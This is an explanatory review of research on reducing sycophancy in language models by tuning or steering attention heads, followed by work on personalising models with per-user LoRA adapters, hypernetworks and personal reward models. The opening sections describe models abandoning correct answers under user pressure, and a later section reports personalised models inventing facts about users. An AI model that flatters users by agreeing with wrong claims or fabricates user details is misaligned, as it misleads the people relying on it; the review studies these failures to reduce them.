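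O'Brien and colleagues' own method trains about 3% of the hidden units in the MLP layers, chosen with a sycophancy classifier. On the larger model, it cut agreement on philosophy from 98.71% to 60.81% but increased agreement on politics from 74.20% to 86.13%. The training data also differed, so these results don't show that MLP units are a better target than heads. In O'Brien and colleagues' examples, users stated false beliefs, which is closer to the opinion questions than asking "Are you sure?"

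The weak transfer may occur because different kinds of pressure act through different heads, so training heads selected under one kind could leave many of those involved in another unchanged. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several kinds of pressure. When the user named a wrong answer, roughly the same early heads mattered whether the user gave its letter, described it in other words or proposed it in a second turn, with eight of the top ten heads the same each time. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and the correlation between the heads' effects was just 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this challenge carried the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it.

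### A direct comparison on SmolLM3-3B

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) reports a test that comes closer to isolating the choice of heads. The paper is mainly about a reinforcement learning method, but it includes a reimplementation of pinpoint tuning as a baseline. Another baseline applies LoRA to all the attention heads, using the same 1,600 training examples.

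The researchers used true-or-false questions, each asked once on its own and once with a statement from the user that argued for the wrong answer. A flip is a question on which the model's two answers differ. They used path patching on 128 training questions to rank all 576 attention heads of SmolLM3-3B, then trained the top 32. To check the ranking, they disabled these heads and, separately, 32 random ones. The measure of preference for the sycophantic answer was 0.43 with the selected heads disabled and 0.59 with the random ones disabled, so the ranking had found heads that mattered for this behaviour.

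The reimplementation trains the heads through rank-8 LoRA, whereas the original method changes their weights directly. Its learning rate of $10^{-4}$ is ten times the highest that Chen and colleagues used for pinpoint tuning. It also finds and trains the heads on stated opinions instead of the "Are you sure?" challenge. The adapter covers only the query and output matrices, as in the original method for models whose heads share keys and values.

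The researchers tested each model with two sets of instructions. Under the first, which was used in training, the model only has to give an answer. Under the second, it also has to predict what percentage of people would answer "true".

| Method | Flips, trained instructions | Flips, other instructions | Accuracy without user's opinion, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 26.6% | 91% |
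| LoRA on 32 heads | 3% | 19% | 76% |
| LoRA on all heads | 1% | 2% | 97% |

With the instructions used in training, the two methods differed by only two of the test's 100 questions, so they did about equally well. With the other instructions, pinpoint tuning's reduction in flips wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.10$), and the model became less accurate even when nobody was pressing it to agree. LoRA on all the heads kept its full benefit with these instructions.

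Mytsyk and colleagues attribute the failure to tuning only 32 heads on a single format. The single format can't be the whole explanation, because the other model had the same training examples. The number of heads might explain the failure, but so might the learning rate, which was twice as high for the 32 heads as for the full set. Early in training, the 32-head model often stopped producing readable answers. At the first check, only 37 of 100 questions had a readable answer both with and without the user's opinion, compared with 92 for LoRA on all heads. Each method also had only one training run. The result is a good reason to test a pinpoint-tuned model with different instructions before using it, though it doesn't establish that selecting heads causes the problem.

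Selecting heads saved little here. The estimated training compute was the same for both methods, before counting the path patching.

### Reading the signal and changing it

Path patching is one way to look for sycophancy inside a model. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect the behaviour from the model's internal vectors. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes of the form

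$$p(\text{sycophantic}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Here $h$ is the output of one head, one MLP layer or the residual stream at one depth, and training finds the direction $w$ that best separates conversations in which the model abandons a correct answer from those in which it keeps it.

In Gemma, accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLP layers. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers was highly accurate. These figures may partly reflect apologetic wording, which was typical of the sycophantic conversations.

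Sycophancy may be detectable in a component but not controllable there. Genadi and colleagues tested for control by steering, which changes the vectors while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged. They moved $h$ away from the sycophantic direction and measured how often the model changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after a challenge.

| Where they steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
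|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP layer | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering the selected heads worked best on both models, even though Gemma's most accurate probes were on the residual stream. On Llama, steering in a random direction also reduced the sycophancy rate by nine points, so part of the effect there seems to come from any disturbance to the activations. Instructing the model to stay truthful lowered Llama's rate to 37.5% but didn't help Gemma.

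In one example, the steered model still apologised and told the user they were right to question it, then repeated its correct answer. The direction for sycophancy also differed from a previously known direction for truthfulness. Steering along the truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but didn't change how often the model flipped its answers, so a more accurate model won't necessarily flip less often when users question it.

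Both approaches identify a small number of heads, but sycophancy may still depend on weights elsewhere. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) identified eight heads in each of three models that strongly affected responses to misleading hints. Restoring these heads' outputs to what they were without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes the hints caused, while restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Yet copying the pretrained model's query and output weights into such heads in an aligned model barely changed how often it was sycophantic. The heads carry the user's influence in both the pretrained and aligned models, but the changes from alignment training seem to lie largely outside those weights, perhaps in the layers that feed the heads. That would help explain why random heads worked so well for Chen and colleagues, and why LoRA on every head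 did well for Mytsyk and colleagues.

The same pathway also carries useful information from the user. Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal strength, which removed 75% of the extra errors caused by wrong suggestions but also 76% of the improvement from correct ones. An assistant for one person has to accept that person's corrections, so its training data need to include cases in which the user is right, and its tests should measure how often it accepts the user's correction in those cases.

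## How is a model adapted to one person with LoRA?

Adapting a model to one person usually starts with records of what that person has done, such as emails, reviews, ratings and perhaps choices between answers. The most direct way to use LoRA is to train a separate adapter on each person's records. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, call this One PEFT Per User, or OPPU (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning). The main alternative is retrieval, which fetches relevant items from the person's history and puts them in the prompt without changing the weights.

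### One adapter per user

OPPU has two training stages. The first adapts the shared model to a task. In film tagging, for example, the model reads a description of a film and chooses the tag that a particular user gave the film. Tan and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on examples from many other users and merged it into the model. Without this stage, each private adapter would have to learn both the task and the user's habits from one person's records.

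The second stage freezes the merged model and gives each user $u$ a new adapter, which trains only on that user's history $H_u$:

$$L_u = -\sum_{(x,y)\in H_u} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{task}}+\Delta\theta_u}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{task}}$ stands for the merged weights, and training changes only $\Delta\theta_u$. The loss is the ordinary supervised loss, with the user's past behaviour as the target. Some histories don't have the form of the task. For example, when the task is to paraphrase a tweet, the history contains only tweets, so the adapter learns to predict the next token in those tweets. A user with suitable hardware could run the second stage locally, without sending the history to the provider.

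The researchers tested OPPU with Llama-2-7B on seven tasks from *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of short personalised classification and writing tasks. For each task, they took the 100 users with the longest histories as test users and used the remaining users for the first stage of training. The average history length varied by task, from 56 tagged films to 960 product reviews. For the retrieval baseline, the first-stage prompts included retrieved items, so the model was trained to use them.

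| Task | No personalisation | Adapter only | Four retrieved items only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging (accuracy) | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Citation matching (accuracy) | 65.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
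| Titles of research papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.526 |
| Tweet paraphrasing (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.562 | 0.581 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with the text the person actually wrote. The adapter improved on the unpersonalised model in every task, but retrieving four items worked better than the adapter in five of the seven. Combining the two methods worked best in six. On film tagging, they added 12 and 14 points separately and 17 together, so much of the information they contributed overlapped.

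Some of these differences are based on very few questions. The film test had 3,302 questions, but the product rating test had only 112. The unpersonalised model's average error of 0.223 on the product rating test amounts to 25 stars in total, which the adapter reduced to 20.

### When the history doesn't resemble the query

Retrieval depends on finding a past record relevant to the query. To test what happens without one, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 records in each user's history that were least similar to the query. In citation matching, where the model picks which of two papers an author cited, accuracy with one retrieved item fell from 65.9%, the same as the unpersonalised model, to 62.6%. The adapter's accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

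It makes sense that an adapter would do better than retrieval when the retrieved records are dissimilar, because an irrelevant record in the prompt can distract the model, while an adapter reflects patterns across the whole history. In one example, retrieval found no close match for a film and the model gave the wrong tag, but the adapter had picked up the user's habit of tagging films "based on a book". The citation test is thin evidence by itself, though, since it had 123 questions and the model got 81 right without personalisation, 77 with retrieval and 84 with the adapter. Results on the other tasks were mixed. For paper titles, retrieval dropped to the unpersonalised level and the adapter kept part of its gain. For tweets, retrieval stayed ahead of the adapter even with dissimilar records, at 0.543 against 0.528.

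Nearly all of the adapter's gain came from seeing which tag the user had given to which film. When the film histories contained descriptions without tags, the adapter scored 48.6%, and with tags but no descriptions it scored 49.9%. Both are close to the 47.8% without personalisation.

### Adapters against retrieval in later studies

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) reports a much less favourable result for adapters. Across seven LaMP tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by an average of 14.92%, private adapters by 1.07%, and the two combined by 15.98%.

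Two differences in set-up probably explain most of the disagreement. To protect privacy, Salemi and Zamani kept each user's data from influencing any other user's model, which rules out OPPU's first stage. They also didn't restrict the test to the 100 most active users, and they found that adapters helped more when a user had more data. Adapters gave the largest gain on writing subject lines for private emails, which the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

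In two studies, personal adapters trained on very little data improved results only slightly. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, trained OPPU adapters on a single news item per user. Accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 78.3% for the unpersonalised model, but a measure that weights all news categories equally didn't improve. Google's Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, gave each user eight examples, enough for two training steps. On product reviews, the personal adapters raised ROUGE-1 from 33.06 to 33.27 with a small Gemma model. Scores improved for 60% of users, compared with the half or so expected by chance if personalisation made no difference.

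Adapters look better with full histories. Sui and colleagues reran OPPU and retrieval three times each on six LaMP tasks, and OPPU, the adapter method, did better on five. Retrieval did better on news categories, 81.7% to 80.1%. But their retrieval baseline was rather weak. It scored 55.2% on film tagging, where Tan and colleagues had reached 58.7% with one retrieved item and 62.2% with four.

Combining an adapter with retrieval doesn't always help either. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. On film tagging, the adapter raised accuracy from 59.5% to 67.9%, but adding retrieval lowered it to 54.2%, below the unpersonalised model. On paper titles, the adapter alone scored slightly below the unpersonalised model. It is unclear how much of this comes from the newer model and how much from the settings. Both reruns appear in papers that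 propose a rival method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Someone building a personal assistant would have to test the combination on the model they intend to use.

### Habits and facts

A single average score can also hide that adapters and retrieval are good at different things. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested style and factual memory separately, using Qwen3-4B. For style, Deng trained an adapter for each of 50 story writers and measured how well the model predicted that writer's unseen text. The adapter improved the log-probability by 0.473 nats per token, compared with 0.060 for five retrieved passages.

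To test recall of facts, Deng used 50 invented users, each with a history of conversations, and asked about things they had or hadn't mentioned. The adapters recalled stated facts more often than retrieval did. But when asked about something the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy, the adapted model correctly answered that it had no record only 8.7% of the time, against 99.0% for retrieval. Part of this gap arose because only the retrieval prompt included an instruction to answer this way when there was no relevant record. With the same instruction, the adapted model reached 53.3%.

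A model personalised with an adapter may invent facts about the user because it has little evidence that a fact is missing. With retrieval, the prompt shows when nothing relevant was found. An adapter shifts the probabilities of answers and leaves no separate list of what the user's history contained. In a personal assistant, inventing an allergy is a worse error than sounding slightly impersonal.

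The advantage in style is less certain. It disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the adapter gained only 0.003 nats per token more than the comparison. For the Qwen texts, judge models from one company chose the adapter's version in about 60% of pairs, but one from another company chose it in 46%.

An adapter can also appear to personalise a model when it has mostly made the model better informed in general. In an experiment by Wigbels and colleagues, adapters trained on people's web histories raised a small model's log-probability for the answers participants had given on a knowledge test by 0.079 nats. But on questions a participant had got wrong, the adapter made that person's particular wrong answer less likely. Retrieval from the same web pages added almost nothing, with or without the adapter.

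### Imitating a user and pleasing one

All of these adapters learn to reproduce what a person wrote or did. That suits a tool that drafts emails in the user's name, but it can be wrong for an assistant that answers questions, because people don't necessarily want to read what they would have written. A doctor who writes terse notes may want long explanations of a new drug, and a learner of English doesn't want the assistant to copy their mistakes.

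Preferences between answers are closer to what user-specific alignment needs. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on the same data. Each user completed a fixed questionnaire of about 100 questions, choosing one of several ready-made answers to each. One dataset had eight users who differed in the level, detail and tone they liked. The other had ten characters from a fantasy game choosing between three actions. GPT-4o simulated all the users, which is the study's main weakness.

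Supervised fine-tuning used only the chosen answers as targets, while DPO also used the rejected ones. When the models were trained on half of the questionnaire, a judge model preferred the answers from supervised fine-tuning to those of the untrained model 69.0% of the time, and those from DPO 75.3%. Retrieving similar questions from the user's questionnaire gave a preference rate of 66.3%.

Most people have never filled in such a questionnaire. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that without explicit labels, DPO's success depends heavily on how one constructs the pairs. For example, a developer could use the user's own text as the preferred answer and a generic model answer as the rejected one. This sharpens the training contrast, but the adapter would still learn to write like the user.

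### Learning a person's preferences from few choices

A provider can also train a personal reward model, which scores answers for one user, and use it to pick or train better answers. A reward model shared by all users would average conflicting tastes away, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes. With a personal reward $r_u$, the usual model of a choice between two answers is

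$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r_u(q,y^+) - r_u(q,y^-)\big).$$

The difficulty is that one user provides little data. In the four-answer questionnaire, 50 training choices carry at most $50 \times \log_2 4 = 100$ bits of information about the user. Even a rank-1 adapter can store far more than that, so it can memorise the choices without learning the pattern behind them.

That seems to be what happened when Thonet and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B. On the fantasy characters, where guessing would give 33.3%, a reward model with all its weights trainable predicted 97.9% of the training choices and 62.6% of new ones. With LoRA, it predicted 78.7% and 58.8%. LoRA overfitted less but didn't predict new choices any better.

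Their own reward model has only 20 trainable numbers per user. GPT-4o first reads the questionnaire, without any user's choices, and names 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour or technical detail. A small language model then scores every answer on each feature from 1 to 5. The personal reward is a weighted sum of these scores:

$$r_u(q,y) = \sum_{f=1}^{20} \lambda_{u,f}\,\phi_f(q,y).$$

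Training fits only the weights $\lambda_{u,f}$. Suppose there were two features, brevity and humour, and a user had weights of 1 and 0.2. An answer with scores of 5 and 1 would get a reward of 5.2, and an answer with scores of 2 and 4 would get 2.8. The predicted probability that the user chooses the first answer would be $\sigma(2.4) \approx 0.92$.

On new choices by the fantasy characters, this reward model scored 63.9% when Llama rated the features and 69.4% when Phi-4-Mini, another small model, did. Fitting the weights for eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary CPU, while training the full reward models took about 50 minutes on a GPU. The researchers then sampled several answers from the language model, fine-tuned it on those the reward model ranked highest, and repeated the process. A judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the untrained model's 77.1% of the time,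 slightly above the rate for DPO. The method still worked well with 16 choices per user.

A weighted sum of features can't represent a preference like "brief about the news but thorough about my health" unless one of the features already combines topic and length. A LoRA reward model could represent it, but would need enough examples of both topics to learn it.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, find the features from other people's choices instead of asking a language model to name them. Imagine a table with one row for each user and one column for each possible answer, filled with rewards. LoRe assumes that this table has low rank, so that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. The reward for one user is then

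$$r_u(q,y) = w_u^\top R(q,y),$$

where $R$ is a shared network that outputs $B$ basic rewards, and $w_u$ holds $B$ non-negative weights that add up to 1. Training learns $R$ and the weights together from many users. For a new user it freezes $R$ and fits only $w_u$, so with five basic rewards there are just four free numbers to learn. "Low rank" means something different here from what it means in LoRA: it restricts how people's tastes can differ, and puts no limit on how the language model's weights can change. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a very similar weighted sum.

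These methods need only a few choices from each user because they also learn from other people's data. *POPI* (2025), which infers a user's preferences in ordinary language, needs four to eight labelled pairs from each person, but its shared training used 20,000 samples per dataset, each from a different user. Someone with unusual tastes may not fit the patterns such a system has learned. Augenstein and colleagues raise this problem with hypernetworks, networks that generate adapters from a user's examples, and expect that only fine-tuning on the person's own data would help such a user much.

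Comparisons also leave out something that ratings would include. As *PerSPL* (2026) explains, one can add any amount $c(q,u)$ to the rewards of all the answers to a question without changing the predicted choices:

$$\big(r_u(q,y^+) + c\big) - \big(r_u(q,y^-) + c\big) = r_u(q,y^+) - r_u(q,y^-).$$

So the data record which answer the user preferred, but not whether either was good. This matters when all the options are poor. Grog, a simulated character who is an aggressive half-orc, had to choose among actions that were mostly too polite for him. A judge rated the fit of his chosen actions at 2.87 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.46 across all characters. The feature-based method scored higher than his chosen actions, at 3.30, because it could learn from his choices that he wanted more directness and then look for answers that were more direct than the options.

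### Selected layers and heads for each user

OPPU and the later comparisons with it train new LoRA matrices for each person, while Thonet and colleagues train all of a reward model's weights, a LoRA adapter or 20 numbers. None of this work tunes a few existing layers or attention heads separately for each user. The evidence for surgical and pinpoint tuning comes from changes meant for everyone, such as answering in the right language or standing by an answer when challenged, so applying it to individual users is an extrapolation.

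The nearest test is a variant in Deng's study that limited each user's LoRA adapter to the query and value matrices of layers 24 to 31. When the model could output only valid product ratings, this variant scored 63.0% on a paired test of the user's preferences, and the other variants scored between 60.0% and 66.0%. These results, from 50 users, show no sign that restricting the layers helped or hurt.

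Deng also removed parts of adapters after training. Setting the query corrections in layers 21 to 35 to zero made the model 33 percentage points better at recognising that a user had never mentioned something but 20 points worse at recalling what the user had mentioned. The same part of the adapter apparently supported both true and invented memories, which suggests that choosing layers won't easily separate the two.

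Pinpoint tuning would be harder to personalise because path patching needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Such pairs are simple to write for "Are you sure?" but much harder to write for a taste that someone has shown in 50 choices. One could use data from many people to find the heads that control brevity or formality once, then train those heads separately for each user. It would be worth comparing this method with a LoRA adapter of equal size applied to every layer.

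### What do LaMP scores measure?

LaMP is a useful test because it compares a model's outputs with what real people wrote or chose, so a high score doesn't depend on a judge model's estimate of what would suit them. A good score on film tagging is decent evidence that an adapter has captured some regularity in a user's behaviour.

Part of that regularity may simply be that some answers are more common than others. On a sample of LaMP's product ratings, Deng found that always guessing the most common rating was right 59.5% of the time, while the personal adapters were right 31.5% of the time. Many of the adapters' errors were in format, such as "4/5" instead of "4". Allowing only the digits 1 to 5 raised their accuracy to 100%, which suggests a flaw in the test, since nobody's ratings are that predictable. Comparing an adapter with always guessing the user's own most frequent tag or rating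 would show how much more than that it has learned, but Tan and colleagues don't report this comparison for OPPU.

It also helps to test a person's adapter on other people's text. Wigbels and colleagues' adapters improved prediction by 0.380 nats per token on unseen web pages from the same person, and by about 0.273 on other people's pages. Roughly 70% of the improvement was therefore not personal, which a comparison with the unadapted model alone would not have shown.

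The writing tasks have a different weakness. ROUGE-1 scores a text by how many words it shares with what the person actually wrote, even if they would have been happier with another version. If a journalist's real headline was "Five ways to save money", then "Five ways to lose money" scores 0.8 because it shares four of the five words, while "How to spend less" scores about 0.2.

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on the measure. In Augenstein and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, the small Gemma model predicted a user's real posts better with that user's examples in the prompt than with a personal adapter. But the posts it wrote with those examples scored 23.06 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, against 26.84 with the adapter and 26.68 without personalisation. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that a ranking model with no preference labels matched one of the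 strongest personal reward models when both chose among 64 candidate texts. That comparison was also scored by word overlap, so a model could gain little from knowing what a user prefers to read.

None of this tests alignment very directly. LaMP users don't ask for medical advice, argue with a correct answer or request something harmful. If a user always gives one brand five stars, the right prediction is five stars, but if that user asks an assistant for an honest comparison of brands, the answer should sometimes disappoint them. The benchmark also tests one task at a time, so an adapter could score well on writing headlines while making the model worse at other tasks.

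Better evidence would have to come from the users themselves. Bose and colleagues note that researchers can't ask the people in a fixed dataset about newly generated answers, and that the judge models used instead tend to favour majority tastes. A more convincing study would let people compare answers from their own adapter, a stranger's adapter and the same model with retrieval, without knowing which was which. It would also include questions on which the user is mistaken, and count how often each version agrees with the mistake.

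## How much of a personal adapter must be personal?

A stranger's adapter would probably work fairly well for a given user. Most of the improvement from Wigbels and colleagues' adapters carried over to other people's pages, so a provider that trains one adapter per person repeats much of the same training. It could instead train the common part once, on data from many users, and keep only a small personal part for each.

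### The overlap between private adapters

Sui and colleagues measured how much separately trained adapters have in common. They trained private OPPU adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B for about 350 users across four LaMP tasks.

Each adapter adds a matrix $D_u$ to a frozen matrix, and the correction $D_u x$ is a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is one fixed pattern of changes across those numbers, such as "raise the third and lower the tenth by half as much". The energy of an adapter is the sum of the squared entries of $D_u$, which measures the overall size of the change. From one group of users, the researchers found the 32 directions that held the most energy on average. They then measured how much of the energy of other users' adapters lay along them:

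$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert Q^\top D_u \rVert_F^2}{\lVert D_u \rVert_F^2},$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the 32 directions. If an adapter with only two outputs always produced a multiple of $(3, 4)$, for example, the first axis alone would cover $9/25$, or 36%, of its energy.

The 32 directions covered between 54% and 68%, depending on the task. Random directions covered 0.78%, which is just 32 divided by 4,096.

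Much of this overlap arises because all the adapters start from the same frozen model and learn the same task, so they tend to push its outputs in similar directions whoever wrote the examples. To check this, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained new adapters on them. Directions from these adapters still covered 38% to 54% of the energy in real users' adapters. Directions from real users covered 14 to 21 percentage points more, which suggests that real people differ in some structured ways, but this structure accounts for the smaller part of the overlap.

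The measure also leaves out the matrix $A$, which determines which inputs trigger a correction. A provider that fixed 32 output directions for everyone would still have to store each user's $A$, so it would save only about half the space. A direction with little energy can also matter a lot, so the uncovered third or more might be what sets a user apart.

A second experiment gives a better reason to share components. For film tagging and news categories, the researchers calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the loss on individual queries, then ranked the directions by effect. The rankings for two queries from the same user had an average correlation of 0.15 on films and 0.40 on news, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 for queries from different users. Yet differences between queries from the same user accounted for 83% of the variation on films and 61% on news.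 The most useful mixture of directions therefore depends on the person and even more on the query, whereas an ordinary private adapter applies the same correction matrix to every query.

### Eight trained numbers per user

Sui and colleagues' method, LINEUP, uses a bank of 32 LoRA adapters, which they call factors. Each factor has rank 4 and modifies the query and value matrices in every layer. The researchers trained all the factors together on data from many users.

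For a user $u$ with a query $x$, LINEUP gives each factor a score:

$$s_u = W_H e_u, \qquad z_{u,x} = s_u + \lambda W_Q e_x .$$

Here $e_u$ summarises the user's history in 256 numbers, which come from averaging the embeddings of its tokens, and $e_x$ does the same for the query. The matrices $W_H$ and $W_Q$ are the same for everyone. The history scores $s_u$ first narrow the bank to 4 or 16 candidates, depending on the task. The query then adjusts the scores, and the four highest-scoring candidates form the adapter:

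$$D_{u,x} = \sum_k w_k F_k ,$$

where $F_k$ is a factor and softmax turns the scores into the weights $w_k$. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would give weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

The only part that LINEUP trains for each person is a code $c_u$ of eight numbers. In one to three of the middle layers, it adds a further correction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + V c_u .$$

The layer's matrix $V$ is the same for all users. A simple formula estimates $c_u$ from the history, and ten training steps on the user's own records refine the estimate.

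The code takes 16 bytes, compared with 8.4 MB for a private adapter of 4.19 million weights. LINEUP also needs the person's 32 history scores for every query, and storing those would bring the total to 80 bytes. The shared parts take 151 MB, so LINEUP needs less storage than private adapters once there are 17 users.

The table compares the methods on users who took no part in the shared training, averaged over three runs.

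| Task | No personalisation | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging (accuracy) | 47.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Titles of research papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweet paraphrasing (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

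LINEUP also beat private adapters on three longer writing tasks, with the largest gain on product reviews (0.402 against 0.346). Some of the gains in the table are small or rest on little data. On the small product ratings test, the improvement totals about three stars. On news categories, a method that trains a small change to the model's hidden vectors for each user came within half a point of LINEUP.

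Very little of the gain came from training on the individual. On film tagging, the shared factors alone raised accuracy from 47.0% to 63.4%. Adding the guessed code raised it to 63.9%, and training the code raised it to 64.5%. The user's history still mattered a lot, because it determined which factors the model used. When each user got a random set of candidates, accuracy was only 49.7%. Leaving out the query's scores gave an accuracy of 58.5%.

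### Users with little history

A shared bank should help new users most. With a single past news item per user, LINEUP scored 80.6% on news categories, compared with 79.3% for private adapters. On a measure that weights all categories equally, LINEUP's score rose from 0.560 with one item to 0.621 with the full history, so it did benefit from more history. Retrieval caught up at 32 items, where both scored 0.588.

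The results for headline writing are harder to credit to personalisation. LINEUP scored 0.219 with one past headline and 0.222 with all of them, so one headline gave about 90% of the improvement over the unpersonalised model. Private adapters also barely improved with more headlines, from 0.215 to 0.216. One headline can't reveal much about a journalist's style, so both methods probably made the model better at writing news headlines for anyone.

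Sui and colleagues also work out when it is worth training the code at all. In a simplified model with a quadratic loss, and without the penalty that keeps the code near its starting point, training one direction of the code helps on average if

$$q\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] > \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the initial guess and the user's best value, $q$ measures how strongly the loss depends on that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the user's examples, and $n$ is the number of examples. If the left side is 0.05 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, training helps only with more than 20 examples. With fewer, the initial guess, which is based on other people, is probably better unless the user is very different from them.

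This suggests giving each person more trainable parameters as their history grows, but the experiments so far only weakly support that. Using 32 parameters instead of eight raised film-tagging accuracy to 65.3% but slightly lowered the other three scores measured.

### Writing an adapter in one pass

LINEUP still trains something for each user, though only for ten steps. A hypernetwork avoids this per-user training by generating the adapter directly. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one called Profile-to-PEFT in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*.

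The language model first writes a summary of the user's history. The program adds the past records most relevant to the query, and an embedding model turns the whole text into a vector $e$. To write the adapter for matrix type $m$ in layer $l$, the hypernetwork $f$ combines $e$ with learned vectors that identify the matrix and the layer:

$$(A_{m,l}, B_{m,l}) = f\big([\,e,\; E_m,\; E_l\,]\big).$$

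During training, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from a user's earlier records, the adapter is attached to the frozen language model, and the ordinary supervised loss is computed on that user's later records. The gradient passes back through the language model and the adapter but updates only the hypernetwork. After training on enough users, the hypernetwork can generate adapters for users who weren't in its training data. Generating an adapter takes 0.57 seconds per user, compared with about 20 seconds to train a private LoRA adapter. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so it would save time overall after roughly 1,400 users.

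The difference in quality is less clear. On ten tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, Profile-to-PEFT had better averages than private adapters, with 58.0% against 56.8% on classification and a ROUGE-1 of 0.322 against 0.301 on writing, but each method won five tasks. Private adapters did much better on product ratings, with an average error of 0.281 against 0.383. Profile-to-PEFT had its largest lead on tweets, at 0.442 against 0.353, where private adapters did worse than the untuned model.

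That last result suggests that the baseline was unfair. The hypernetwork learned from other users, but Tan and colleagues seem to have trained the private adapters directly on the base model, without the first stage of OPPU, which learns the task from other users. When Sui and colleagues repeated the comparison with that stage included, private adapters beat Profile-to-PEFT on five of six tasks, including by almost ten points on film tagging.

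It is also uncertain how personal the generated adapters are. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the user profiles, classification accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5%, almost the same as without personalisation. When they used a random user's profile, accuracy fell only to 57.0%. The first result implies that nearly all the benefit depends on having the right profile, which conflicts with the second, where most of the benefit remained.

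### Adapters on a phone

Hypernetworks are especially attractive for phones, where training is impractical. Augenstein and colleagues note that a high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory for everything it runs, and the weights of one typical phone model take up 3.2 GB even at 4 bits each. Developers size such a model so that it can just about generate text in the memory available, which leaves no room for the activations, gradients and optimiser state that training needs. Putting the user's examples in the prompt avoids training, but it slows down every reply and takes up space the current conversation may need.

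Their hypernetwork runs entirely on the phone and reuses the language model that is already there. With a small LoRA adapter attached, this model reads a few of the user's examples, and the average of its output vectors becomes the user vector $e_u$. For each matrix that the personal adapter needs, a small two-layer network turns $e_u$ into 16 coefficients and uses them to mix 16 learned matrices $P_k$. Leaving out constant terms,

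$$A_u = \sum_{k=1}^{16} c_k(e_u)\, P_k ,$$

and likewise for $B_u$. This is close to LINEUP's mixture of factors, except that every matrix has its own mixture. For a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, the extra parts come to 14 million weights and produce a rank-4 adapter of 630,000. The phone can then delete the extra parts and keep the adapter.

Google would train the hypernetwork once, on its servers. The first stage trains the reader to give different users different vectors. The second stage splits each user's examples into two sets, generates an adapter from one set and measures the adapter's loss on the other. The researchers also trained the adapted model to match, for each token, the probabilities of a teacher model that had the user's examples in its prompt.

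On product reviews, the hypernetwork raised ROUGE-1 from 33.06 to 34.08 and improved the score for 77% of users, compared with 60% for the briefly trained personal adapters. The gain was about as large on Reddit posts. For research paper titles, the gain was half a point, and only 55% of users benefited.

Augenstein and colleagues also gave each user an adapter built from someone else's examples. The score on reviews fell to 31.93, below the unpersonalised model's score, so it mattered whose examples an adapter was built from.

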